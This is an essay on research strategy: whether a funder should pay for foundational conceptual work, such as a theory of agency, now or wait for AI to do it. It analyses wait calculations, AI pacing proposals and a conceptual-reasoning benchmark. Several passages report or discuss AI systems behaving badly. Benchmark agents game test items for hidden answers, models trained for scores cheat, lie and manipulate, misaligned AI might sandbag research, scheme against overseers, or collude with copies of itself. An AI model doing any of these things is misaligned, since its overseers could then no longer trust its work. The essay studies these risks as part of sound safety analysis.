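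A first-pass answer should take a week or two. It is the hedge that Vaintrob and colleagues recommend, and it also shows what people already know. One group had AI screen 700 Erdős conjectures that Bloom's website listed as open, and human experts then evaluated the results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the group counted 13 as answered, eight of which had already been answered in the literature. The theorist could have an AI system search biology, economics and philosophy for definitions of agency before she writes another.

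Data that can only be collected over time come next because, as in the study of ageing, no later researcher can make up for a missing year. For digital minds, a yearly survey could track what the public believes about the interests of AI systems. The theory of agency needs little data of this kind, except for a log of the theorist's failed definitions. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish what worked and leave out what they tried without success. The log would take her almost no effort to keep, and she would struggle to reconstruct it in five years.

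Criteria for a good answer matter most where no experiment or proof can settle the question. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Charbel-Raphaël doubted Nesov's argument but thought guidance on method or verification might be the best kind to leave. Criteria for a definition of agency could start with a list of cases, such as a thermostat, a bacterium, a company and a chatbot playing a character. Anyone proposing a definition would have to show that it gives the expected verdict on each case or explain why that verdict was wrong.

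The theorist should test the criteria before anyone relies on them. The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment found hidden answers by submitting both possibilities for a test item and seeing which one raised their score. None of the researchers had predicted such tricks. Someone could similarly tailor a definition to fit every case on a published list, so the theorist should keep a few cases unpublished.

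A precise problem statement prevents an AI system from answering a different question. One Erdős problem concerned the "density" of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians can define density in several ways. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while the claim remains open under a third. "Agency" has at least as many definitions. The problem statement is a lower priority than the criteria because AI can already do much of the drafting. For 18 of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, software wrote the formal statement and Bloom checked that it matched what he meant.

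After that, the theorist should try the hardest step, the one most likely to make the programme fail. A failure may save her successors years of work on the easier parts, while a success makes it more likely that AI can do the remaining work. Balaban's techniques for the Yang–Mills problem are the most encouraging example, but we hear about him because the proof succeeded, and there may be many hard first steps that nobody built on. It seems reasonable to limit the attempt to six months or a year, and for her to write up what went wrong if she doesn't succeed.

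New concepts come last because they are slow and hard to judge, and she will judge them better once she has the criteria. They may still take up most of her time, since she could finish everything before them in a year or so.

### What to leave until later

Jurkovic advised researchers to delay engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap compared with other kinds of work. For a theorist, these projects include large simulations of agents, polished software and most routine proofs. *Beyond Final Scores*, an evaluation of seven leading models on 36 long research and development tasks, describes today's AI agents as engineering optimisers whose strong solutions mostly adapt or combine established techniques. It is hard to justify paying someone to spend a year on that kind of work now if a later system could do it in a week.

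Small demonstrations are an exception. Jurkovic noted that engineering-heavy results can be especially easy for others to appreciate, so a modest working example may earn the credibility the rest of the programme needs. It would be reasonable to spend a month on one, but not two years.

Detailed designs for a world that may never arrive can wait too. Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone working out legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents, because the work will be easier with AI help and more information, and because nobody knows whether such systems would matter. They would also postpone asking exactly what goals a misaligned AI would need to have to accept a deal instead of sabotaging people. Rough concepts for thinking about such deals may be worth some early effort.

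### A useful file and a useless manuscript

Suppose the theorist stops after two years and leaves a thirty-page file. In it she states one question, when a group of agents counts as a single agent, and lists the five definitions she tried, each with the case where it failed. She includes fifteen test cases, and the funder holds another five that she never published. She also describes three directions she would try next, in a paragraph each, and says which of her assumptions she trusts least. An AI system could start working from the file right away, and a reader would have some way to tell whether the system had made progress.

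The file resembles the records in *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems that gives each problem's background, status and source, and sometimes a formal statement. Somebody has to maintain such records. *OpenFrontiers* had to remove one problem whose answer was already in the literature, and reclassify four others that people or AI systems solved in 2026.

It also contains things that AI accounts of research tend to neglect. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared public texts about AI results on 11 mathematical problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. The AI texts put more emphasis on having solved the problem and on links between fields, while the human papers put more on methods, limits and questions for later research. The sample is small, and Ding measured wording rather than quality. If the pattern holds,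 a successor may not find the failed attempts and next questions anywhere else.

Now suppose the theorist spends the same two years on a 300-page manuscript. She coins forty terms, defends a single framework throughout, and leaves out the definitions she abandoned. In the last chapter, she calls for further work on the relation between agency and value without saying what would count as an answer. An AI system could add another 300 pages in an afternoon, and nobody could tell whether they were any better.

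## Deciding to wait, and what waiting requires

Even a useful thirty-page file takes the theorist two years, and the funder may prefer that she spend them on a short project. If it turns her down but plans to return to the topic of agency later, it needs a reason to think the later work will be better or cheaper, and some protection in case it isn't.

### Leaving questions to successors

The best-known argument for waiting is in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". Bostrom argues that a discovery makes information available earlier than it would otherwise have been, so its value is the value of having the information during that interval. Someone who wins a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, may have shown great skill but done the world little good if another mathematician would soon have found the same proof. The exceptions are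 results that people use straight away, or that support further work that is important and urgent.

Bostrom then allows that some philosophical questions may be worth answering for their own sake. But he argues that a superintelligence, or even people with moderately enhanced intelligence, would answer them better than today's thinkers can. The quickest way to make philosophical progress may therefore be to postpone some of the eternal questions, leave them to more competent successors, and work in the meantime to make such successors more likely.

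Suppose AI would answer the theorist's question in year 12. If she would finish in year 10, her work provides the answer two years sooner. If she would finish in year 20, its only value is in whatever AI systems or other people use along the way.

This argument applies only to questions whose answers nobody needs soon, and Bostrom exempts philosophy that bears on existential risk. Philosophers have long asked questions like whether digital minds have moral status, but a legislature that votes on that question in 2034 can't wait for a superintelligence to answer it. The argument also assumes that people spend the time they save on something more pressing, because a funder that turns down the theorist and hires nobody in her place saves only her salary.

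### When waiting gets the answer sooner

In 1999 five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when it is quicker to put off a long computation. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that a researcher with a fixed budget buys one computer and uses it until the job is done. If the job takes *T* on today's machine, and the speed that the budget can buy doubles every *d*, then someone who waits for a time *s* before buying will finish after

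*s* + *T* · 2^(−*s*/*d*).

If a job would take *T* months on today's machines and their speed doubles every *d* months, each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the computation. At first it shortens the computation by *T* ln 2/*d* months per month of waiting, so waiting finishes the job sooner only if *T* is greater than *d*/ln 2, or about 1.44*d*. In that case, the best time to buy is when the job would take *d*/ln 2 months on the machines then on sale, which means waiting (*d*/ln 2) · ln(*T* ln 2/*d*) months.

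When computer speed doubles every 18 months, a job that would take less than 26 months on today's machine should start immediately. A job that would take 41.2 months finishes soonest if the researcher waits a year and then buys a new machine. The job then takes 26 months and finishes 3.25 months sooner than if it had started at once.

Starships pose the same problem, since a faster ship that leaves later may overtake a crew that leaves today. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called working out the best departure date the "wait calculation". For a trip of six light years, with growth of 1.4 per cent a year, his answer was to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). The formula for computers gives similar figures if speeds double every hundred years and the trip would take nearly 12,000 years today. Here too, waiting eventually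 stops helping. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017), on a later paper that allows for relativity, reports that later ships will not overtake a crew that travels above a certain speed.

The theorist can switch to each new AI system as it appears, while the astronomers and the crew must keep the machine or ship they started with. The table applies both assumptions, switching and not switching, to her eighteen years of thought.

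| Speed of the work doubles every | Best wait if she must keep her first tools | She then finishes in | If she starts now and upgrades, she finishes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6 years | Year 5.1 | Year 3.8 |
| 2 years | 5.3 years | Year 8.2 | Year 5.7 |
| 5 years | 6.6 years | Year 13.8 | Year 9.0 |
| 10 years | 3.2 years | Year 17.6 | Year 11.7 |
| Never | None | Year 18 | Year 18 |

If she can upgrade, waiting never gets the answer sooner, but it does save her labour. With speed doubling every two years, a two-year wait moves the finish from year 5.7 to year 6.1, a delay of about four and a half months. But she works on the project for only 4.1 years instead of 5.7, and has the first two years for other work. Waiting is therefore the better choice unless having the answer a year earlier is worth more than about 4.4 years of her other work.

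In the bottom row, where AI isn't getting better at her kind of work, *d* is infinite and the finishing time is *s* + *T*. Each year of waiting then delays the answer by a year and saves no labour. She might still do an urgent short project first, but the funder can't claim that waiting reduces the work the theory needs. If she has to keep the tools she starts with, waiting stops helping once the doubling time exceeds about 12.5 years.

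So *d* has to describe AI's progress at this particular work, and progress in programming or mathematics is a poor substitute. In an 80,000 Hours interview published in February 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving in 2024, said that AI helped her friends in machine-learning research much more than it helped with her own mix of speculative thinking and grant decisions. She expected AI to be less useful the further a task was from software engineering. The theorist can estimate *d* by repeating the blind trial of AI on one of her solved problems every few months, though she may need several trials to see a trend.

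AI's ability at conceptual work may not follow a trend, and might stay flat for years and then jump. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same rule for computer simulations, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Kennedy, in a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, thought it would be wrong for a crew to delay in the hope of a breakthrough, because overall growth combines many sectors and no single discovery is likely to change it much. That reasoning is weaker for one narrow ability, where a single new training method might change it a lot. But the theorist can adopt the method whenever it arrives, so the hope of a jump is more a reason to choose carefully which parts she does first than a reason to do nothing.

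### What makes waiting safe

A funder can wait safely if nobody will make a hard-to-reverse choice before the answer arrives, and if each year without the answer does little harm. The funder also needs someone who will be able to resume the work, and needs to decide in advance what will prompt it to look at the question again.

A provisional rule can sometimes remove the danger of lock-in without answering the question. The legislature could decide in 2034 that no AI system may own property until 2040, with the law lapsing then unless legislators renew it. They would need to understand the question only well enough to choose a tolerable rule for six years. They can also favour the choice that is easier to undo. It is easier to refuse ownership now and allow it later than to let AI systems build up property for a decade and then take it away. A company that retires a model can keep a copy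 in case the model later turns out to matter, since it can't restore one it has deleted.

A rule with an expiry date can still become irreversible if people rely on it too heavily. If companies create a billion AI workers under a temporary rule, then by 2040 the workers' owners and customers will depend on them and will lobby to keep the rule, whatever philosophers have concluded by then. A provisional rule therefore works better with a limit on scale, such as a cap on how many systems a company may run under it. Choosing such rules requires some early research, though far less than developing a theory of moral status. The grantmaker who doubted foundational work favoured researching cheap AI welfare measures now, mainly to avoid locking in bad norms.

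The harm done by each year of ignorance differs between the two examples. Lacking a theory of agency does almost no harm in a year when nobody would have used one. But if AI systems already have interests that count, the harm from not knowing this is building up now, and it grows with the number of systems. The funder can't estimate this harm without taking some view on the question it is postponing. On a simple expected-value calculation, a 1 per cent chance that a billion systems are being harmed is as bad as certain harm to ten million. Even a funder who finds that figure alarming doesn't have to start a thirty-year research programme, because cheap precautions would also reduce the harm done by waiting.

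Someone also has to maintain expertise in the subject during the wait. If the theorist spends five years on short projects and trains no students, no one may remember why the earlier definitions failed or be able to tell whether an AI system's definition is any better. Bostrom's successors might be machines, but people would still have to recognise a good answer from them. Paying her for one day a week would probably be enough for her to follow the field, run the trials and maintain her file. Without that funding, the postponed work could easily be abandoned.

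The trigger matters because the case for waiting never expires by itself. As Vaintrob and colleagues pointed out, a little more delay will always bring more and better labour. A funder that reconsiders only when it feels ready may therefore never do so. For the theory of agency, it could agree to look again every twelve months, and sooner if any of these happens:

- An AI system's answer in the blind trial is about as good as hers, which means it is time to buy AI work.
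- Three trials in a row show no improvement, which suggests that waiting isn't making the work cheaper.
- A government or company schedules a decision that the theory would change.
- The last person able to resume the work is about to leave.

The funder should name the person who will check and set aside the money beforehand. Otherwise the trigger only starts a discussion.

### Saving money for later AI research

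A funder that waits can save its money and spend it on research done by AI once that is worth buying. Cotra discussed a large version of this in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in October 2025. Her plan was for "crunch time", the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, which by default might last only about twelve months before systems become too powerful to control. At the time of the interview, more than 80 per cent of grant money from her organisation, Coefficient Giving, paid salaries. She suggested that in a few years AI might do better than most of those people, and that the money should then mostly go on access to models or on renting chips. Coefficient Giving's best plan might be to have billions of dollars ready and spend them very quickly.

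Cotra expected AI to be weak at moral philosophy, perhaps very weak, when crunch time began. But systems that are good at AI research could help fill such gaps, so building an AI that is good at moral philosophy might become worth the effort just when it is most needed.

The money may not buy anything, because a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models to itself. Cotra guessed that the leading companies would be within about a month of one another at the start of crunch time and so would have to keep selling, but she was very unsure what would happen after that. Computing power might also become too expensive, because the companies would want it for training their next models.

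She suggested hedging against a rise in the price of computing by owning chips, which the funder could rent out until it needed them, or shares in companies such as Nvidia. Suppose a $100 million fund is held in cash and the price of computing triples. The fund can then buy a third as much computing as before. If half of it had been in shares that also tripled, it would be worth $200 million and could buy two thirds as much. But if the shares halve while the price of computing stays the same, the fund loses a quarter of its purchasing power. A funder that owned chips would also have to negotiate separately for the models to run on them.

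Spending too early is another risk. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined a foundation that sees the first signs of an intelligence explosion, spends $10 billion, and achieves nothing because the signs were false. He thought he might hesitate for a long time to avoid that mistake, and Cotra agreed that this was plausible. At her organisation, a grant could pass through two to four layers of approval, starting with someone fairly junior, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on a junior employee's judgement. She recommended repeatedly testing whether grantees' work can be automated, and tracking the share of spending that goes on AI, so that the final increase can be less sudden.

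According to Cotra, many people who worry about AI risk dismiss this approach because it relies on the technology causing the problem to solve it. She thought it could work if there is a window of at least six months in which AI is very useful but not yet uncontrollable. There might be no such window if AI becomes superintelligent within weeks, or if it gets extremely good at AI research but nothing else. A misaligned system would also have reason to do the research badly, and readers might not notice the flaws in a theory of agency.

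The theorist's funder gains little by saving her salary instead of hiring her. One salary would barely change a reserve of billions, and a larger reserve won't speed up research in which each step depends on the last unless AI can take each step faster. Cotra herself said that in many cases people should specialise now in whatever AI is likely to find hardest at crunch time. Her example was stockpiling protective equipment, but it is a fair argument for conceptual work too, if people can make progress on it.

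### Slowing AI to gain time

If AI developed more slowly, researchers would have longer before they needed the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities and use the time they gain wisely. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation that would, among other things, make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

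Ninety days is 1 per cent of one of Soares's 25-year serial parts. The wait would apply to each new model, so the delays would add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days, because companies would continue their research with the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. Anthropic has so far adopted a 14-day wait, which delayed superintelligence by 37 days in the same forecasting model. These estimates come from one forecasting model, but even if the 126-day figure is too low by a factor of three, the theorist gains about a year.

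Short delays help more when people can divide the work. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. A large team can fix thousands of separate faults in six weeks, but it can't advance a theory much in that time if each idea depends on the one before.

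How much a delay helps also depends on when it comes. In the earlier example, the research took 12 serial years, the answer was due in year 8, and AI made the work five times faster from year 6, so the latest start was year 4. If a slowdown pushes back both the speed-up and the deadline by a year, the latest start moves to year 5. If it comes after the speed-up and pushes back only the deadline, AI-assisted researchers have three years instead of two. They could do the whole job in 2.4 years, so the latest start moves to year 6.6. Cotra likewise wanted the extra time to come while AI is powerful enough to help and not yet out of control. She would rather spread that stage over 10 or 20 years than pause for a decade and then jump ahead. Slowing AI doesn't help when the deadline doesn't depend on AI progress, such as a vote a legislature has already scheduled.

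Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and a slowdown that held back medicine would mean more such deaths. He opposes a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks whether he would still object if every relevant country joined. The answer matters because a treaty could resolve an objection about China but not one about lost cures.

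Other opponents reject even the mild version. President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes China's *Global Times* describing Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

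Some critics think the proposal is much too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligent AI outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

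If the early period lasted fifteen years instead of five, the theorist could do three quarters of her work before it ended instead of one quarter. But a funder with ten posts has almost no influence over whether that happens, and shouldn't plan on it. The funder could add a binding agreement of several years to its list of triggers. Such an agreement would probably delay both AI's help with the theory and the date when people need it, which would strengthen the case for hiring her straight away.

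## Comparing this with making AI better at the work

The funder could also give the theorist's post to someone who would make AI systems better at conceptual research. If that person succeeded, the improved systems would help with the theory of agency and with many other questions that people have to settle by argument.

The grantmaker who commented on *Which questions can't we punt?* wondered whether Forethought should do any strategy research itself, or just try very hard to make handing strategy over to AI go well, since so much of the plan was to leave research to later AI. The grantmaker thought the two might not differ much in practice, because strategy research could itself supply training data. But a funder with one post to fill still has to decide which of the two that person will spend the year on.

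### The case for better conceptual reasoning

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that once AI can reduce the risks from AI as well as human experts can, its output might dwarf anything people do unaided. A great deal therefore depends on whether AI reaches that point before or after it develops dangerous abilities. Much of the work on AI risk is hard for AI because neither experiment nor mathematics can verify it. Cooper notes elsewhere that this work often concerns AI more capable than any person, which has no obvious precedent, and that people might have to get some of it right first time. If researchers selectively improved AI's ability to do this kind of reasoning, AI might be able to help reduce the risks before it becomes dangerous.

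A later Redwood Research post, *A basic case for differentially accelerating conceptual reasoning capabilities*, recommends improving AI's conceptual reasoning relative to its other abilities. The recommendation assumes that people can do this without improving everything else just as much, and that AI companies won't do enough of it on their own. The companies do have a commercial reason to try, since ordinary science needs conceptual judgement too.

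Recent progress suggests that the gap could widen if nobody acts. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who point to the redactions in METR's report and to Anthropic's growing spending on computing power. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, so work like the theorist's may not be speeding up.

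The Conceptual Reasoning Index is an attempt to measure how well models do conceptual reasoning. Sixty per cent of the score comes from a test in which models rate critiques of short position texts on subjects such as philosophy and decision theory, and the testers compare these ratings with those of human experts. Another 20 per cent measures consistency. For instance, a model shouldn't think two claims are more likely to both be true than either one is. The remaining 20 per cent comes from multiple-choice questions about decisions where someone can predict what the model will do, or where it deals with near copies of itself.

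In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the argument-rating test. Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91, because human ratings are too noisy for even a perfect judge to match them exactly. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected the test to start becoming less useful within about a year, as models approached the ceiling. Claude Fable 5 did worse than Opus 5 on this test, despite beating it on many others, which is slight evidence that conceptual reasoning can improve separately from general ability.

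These results make the alternative look feasible but less necessary. If models improve steadily without the funder's help, the funder should count only the extra improvement it would cause. But rating someone else's objection is much easier than inventing a good definition, and the index doesn't yet measure how well models produce their own arguments.

### How it might be done, and who would judge

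In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't predict when. The blogger also thinks today's models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

One proposal in that essay is an "escalating ladder". Philosophers grade the quality of AI models' reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to train better models. Those models then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to write. For example, readers who could never have written Derek Parfit's books can still tell that they are very good.

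The philosophers matter most when training the first models, since any bad habit they reward there could pass to every later generation. Even if they start well, the standard may slip. If each generation had a 90 per cent chance of preserving it, the chance of it surviving five generations would be 59 per cent, and by then the models might be too far ahead for the philosophers to notice the failure. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the ideal Kantian might reason exactly as well as the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for skill would never decide between them. The suggested check is to train several different models and trust them where they agree. But models that learned from the same books may share the same mistakes, so their agreement may add little evidence, as with the five essays that provide little more evidence than one.

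The essay credits Carl Shulman with a plan that needs fewer philosophers. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different rules of reasoning, such as giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the winners the philosophical questions. Developers could grade the AIs mostly against facts, but nobody can check whether the winning rules also suit philosophy, where being right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Researchers could partly test this by picking the winners on mathematics alone and seeing whether they also forecast best. If they didn't, researchers would have little reason to trust them on ethics.

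AI might also struggle with research on the moral status of digital minds, because a system that isn't conscious might be unable to understand consciousness well enough. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn many human intuitions from their training data, and that if consciousness is necessary, people should build conscious AIs to do the work. The second reply is circular here, because people would have to know which systems are conscious before they could tell whether they had built one.

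Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of good philosophy by default, though he thinks working to get it sooner could matter. He worries more about whether AI will do philosophy in ways people would endorse, which he calls "human-like philosophy". Part of philosophy is extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as deciding whether our moral practices permit medical experiments on pigs. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people can still care a lot about how an AI does it. He suspects that teaching AI human-like philosophy may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics.

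If he is right, the standard itself comes from people, so better judges can't simply replace human ones later. Bentham's Bulldog thinks questions that depend on human attitudes would be easier for AI, since what people would value in other circumstances is a factual matter. But someone still has to say which circumstances count as good reflection, and people will disagree. Carlsmith would first build safe AIs for less delicate tasks, then use them to help with the delicate ones. He makes an exception for manipulation, which he considers more urgent, because the AIs helping with this research could already manipulate the people they help. The theorist would be a poor judge of a definition if the AI that wrote it had also shaped her idea of a good definition.

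Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes what AI would need before people left almost everything to it, including the design of its successors. It would have to be free of hidden aims, good at messy conceptual work, and wise enough to make strategic decisions without much feedback. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because the first such systems, if good enough, would work on making later ones wiser and better aligned. The post puts the chance that the AIs would manage the risks at perhaps over 90 per cent, given a good start and only about a month's lead over outside threats, but expresses much less confidence about how hard a good start is to achieve.

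People could rely on AI for some tasks and do the rest themselves. The theorist, for example, might let AI search for counterexamples while she decides which ones matter. This would work only for a while. Redwood Research suggests that AIs about as able as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster. At that speed, one AI could do two and a half years of human-speed thinking in a month, and she would have to review it. It may also be easier to improve an AI's judgement than to tell whether it has improved enough.

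### Learning to judge by doing the research

The people who built the index had done this kind of research themselves. Emery Cooper, a conceptual researcher, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote the vast majority of the 407 decision-theory questions, and Cooper checked them. Most of the score therefore rests on one person's judgement. But four to six people independently rated each argument in a validation set of about 50 before discussing them. The experts agree with one another much more than models agree with them.

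The theorist could build something similar for agency. Each of her five failed definitions would become a position text, with the case that defeated it as an argument against it. She would add some weaker objections, ask other readers to rate the set without seeing her ratings, then test AI models on it. She could also test whether models can produce good objections. Cooper and colleagues do this by asking one model for a new argument, then giving a second model the scoring rules and some rated arguments on the same position and asking it to rate the new one. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate.

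She couldn't have made this test before trying the definitions, because she wouldn't have known which objections were fatal. So some direct research has to come first. But she doesn't need a finished theory, just as Oesterheld didn't need to settle every dispute in decision theory before writing questions about it. A year or two of serious attempts might be enough.

### Persuasive errors, scheming and speed

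In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In philosophy the score is a reader's approval, so training could produce a system that writes bad but convincing arguments.

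This is also a reason to improve AI's reasoning, as long as the improvement is real. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* finds it plausible that the most likely route to disaster is "slop", AI work that looks good but isn't, and concludes that capabilities researchers and alignment researchers have interests in common. A model that could reliably spot bad arguments would protect readers against the models that write them. However, a developer who used it as the grader in training would also be teaching other models to write bad arguments that it misses. That is another reason for the theorist to keep some of her test cases unpublished.

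A more serious objection is that better reasoning could make AI more dangerous. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) replies to the Redwood post that today's AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning does much to prevent them from scheming, which means hiding their aims and working against the people overseeing them. On this view, people can get more safe work out of AI that is strong at narrow tasks and weak at philosophy. The Redwood authors had called the effect on scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but they expected better reasoning to speed up AI safety even more.

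Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The objection seems especially relevant to the theorist's subject, since an AI that understands what an agent is may be better at working out what its own aims imply. The index's questions about near copies test a skill that could also help copies of an AI cooperate against people. But Claude Fable 5 already answered 98 per cent of the decision-theory questions correctly, so holding back now would do little to keep AI from gaining that skill.

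The work might also speed up AI in general. The AI company Conjecture argues that any case for advancing AI's capabilities in order to align it should have to meet a higher standard, because capabilities get so much more money than alignment. One could reply that companies already invest so heavily in AI that one person building philosophy tests will hardly affect its speed. But that also weakens the case for her work, because a contribution too small to make AI arrive sooner may also be too small to make AI's help arrive sooner, unless hardly anyone else is working on conceptual reasoning.

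### Comparing the next year of work

The funder can compare the two uses of one more year of someone's time. Let Δ*q* be the amount by which a year spent improving AI raises *q*, the chance that AI does far more work on the question in time. Let *V* be what that help is worth, *H* any expected harm from improving AI, and *D* the value of a year of direct research after the discount for being superseded. Improving AI is the better use of the year if

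Δ*q* × *V* − *H* > *D*.

Suppose a good theory of agency, delivered in time, is worth 100 units, and *q* is 40 per cent. If AI doesn't help, a year of the theorist's work raises the chance of getting the theory in time by 2 percentage points. If AI does help, her groundwork still raises it by half a point. The direct value of her year is then

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 units.

Suppose the chance of getting the theory in time is 70 per cent with AI's help and 10 per cent without it, so the help is worth 60 units. If a year spent on tests and training data raises *q* by half a percentage point, it is worth 0.005 × 60 = 0.3 units, less than a quarter of what direct research would achieve.

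But better conceptual reasoning would also help with questions other than agency. The next table shows what the year is worth if the same improvement helps equally with several equally valuable questions, ignoring any harm.

| Questions helped | *q* rises by 0.5 points | *q* rises by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 units | 0.06 units |
| 5 | 1.5 units | 0.3 units |
| 25 | 7.5 units | 1.5 units |

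Direct research is worth 1.4 units. On the more hopeful estimate, improving AI is worth slightly more than that if it helps with five questions, but on the less hopeful one it would have to help with about 25. A funder that cares only about agency should therefore usually fund the theorist, while one that cares about all of conceptual research may have good reason to improve AI. The funder should count only questions that matter to it and that AI could answer before people need the answers.

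Splitting the year between the two may be better than spending all of it on either. If the theorist spends a fifth of the year turning her judgements into graded examples, she gives up 0.28 units of direct research. With five questions at stake, the examples make up for that if they raise *q* by a little under 0.1 percentage points. On the more optimistic estimate, a fifth of a year would raise it by slightly more than that, even if every day is equally useful. The early days are probably more useful, because her first few dozen examples will probably help more than the next few hundred.

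The harm term could outweigh all of this. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 100,000 units of harm, a thousand times the value of the theory. The best figure in the table, 7.5 units, falls to zero if the year's work raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.0075 percentage points. If the work lowers that chance by the same amount, the figure doubles. The funder can't estimate such small changes, and Redwood and williawa disagree even about whether the work raises or lowers the chance.

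The funder can, however, choose a kind of improvement that is less exposed to the dispute. In the earlier estimate for the definition of agency, a ten-point rise in the chance that AI becomes good enough adds 5.7 points to *q*. A ten-point rise in the chance that people recognise and trust the answer adds 5.4, and she can pursue it by training readers and building tests, without making any AI more capable. Her money may also make more difference there if Carlsmith is right that capability will come by default. If she published the tests, though, developers could train on them and make AI more capable that way.

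Direct research is the better choice when people will need the answer before AI could plausibly help, because Δ*q* is then close to zero however good the work on AI is. It is also better when AI companies are already doing most of what the funder would pay for, or when the candidate is a gifted theorist who would be mediocre at building tests. In a subject where nobody can yet say what a good answer looks like, the first year or so should go to direct research in any case, because there is nothing to train or test an AI on. The comparison may come out differently after that, so the funder should repeat it before renewing the grant.

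### Improving human researchers instead

The funder could also try to get more or better human theorists. A doctorate usually takes four to six years, so a student who starts in 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033, at or after the central guess for the end of the early period. Recruiting someone who already has the skills, such as a philosopher of biology who has worked on what makes an organism a unit, might take only a year.

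Enhancing people's abilities would take much longer. Children made more intelligent by genetic methods would need twenty years or more to grow up and learn the subject. Redwood Research mentions that people could instead leave the hard questions to emulated minds (working copies of human brains on computers), or do the research themselves during a pause of several decades, but considers both harder to achieve than relying on AI. Carlsmith lists brain emulation among the things early AIs might help people build. In that case, it would come after the first useful AI help and couldn't replace it.

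Training judges is much quicker than training theorists. The experts who rated the index's validation set spent seven or eight hours in total discussing their ratings. The theorist's funder could run a similar exercise with half a dozen philosophers in a week.

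## Funding slow research and judging its progress

Even if the comparison favours the theorist, she may not get the post. A grants officer who backs a two-year project can soon show a result, whereas one who backs a theory of agency may have changed jobs before anyone knows whether it worked. Officers also have little time to examine hard cases. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi (2025) describes recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Working well over the required hours still left too little time to investigate every promising application seriously, so Zvi had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. One easy rule of thumb is to count recent publications, which puts slow research at a disadvantage.

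### How AI use tilts the comparison

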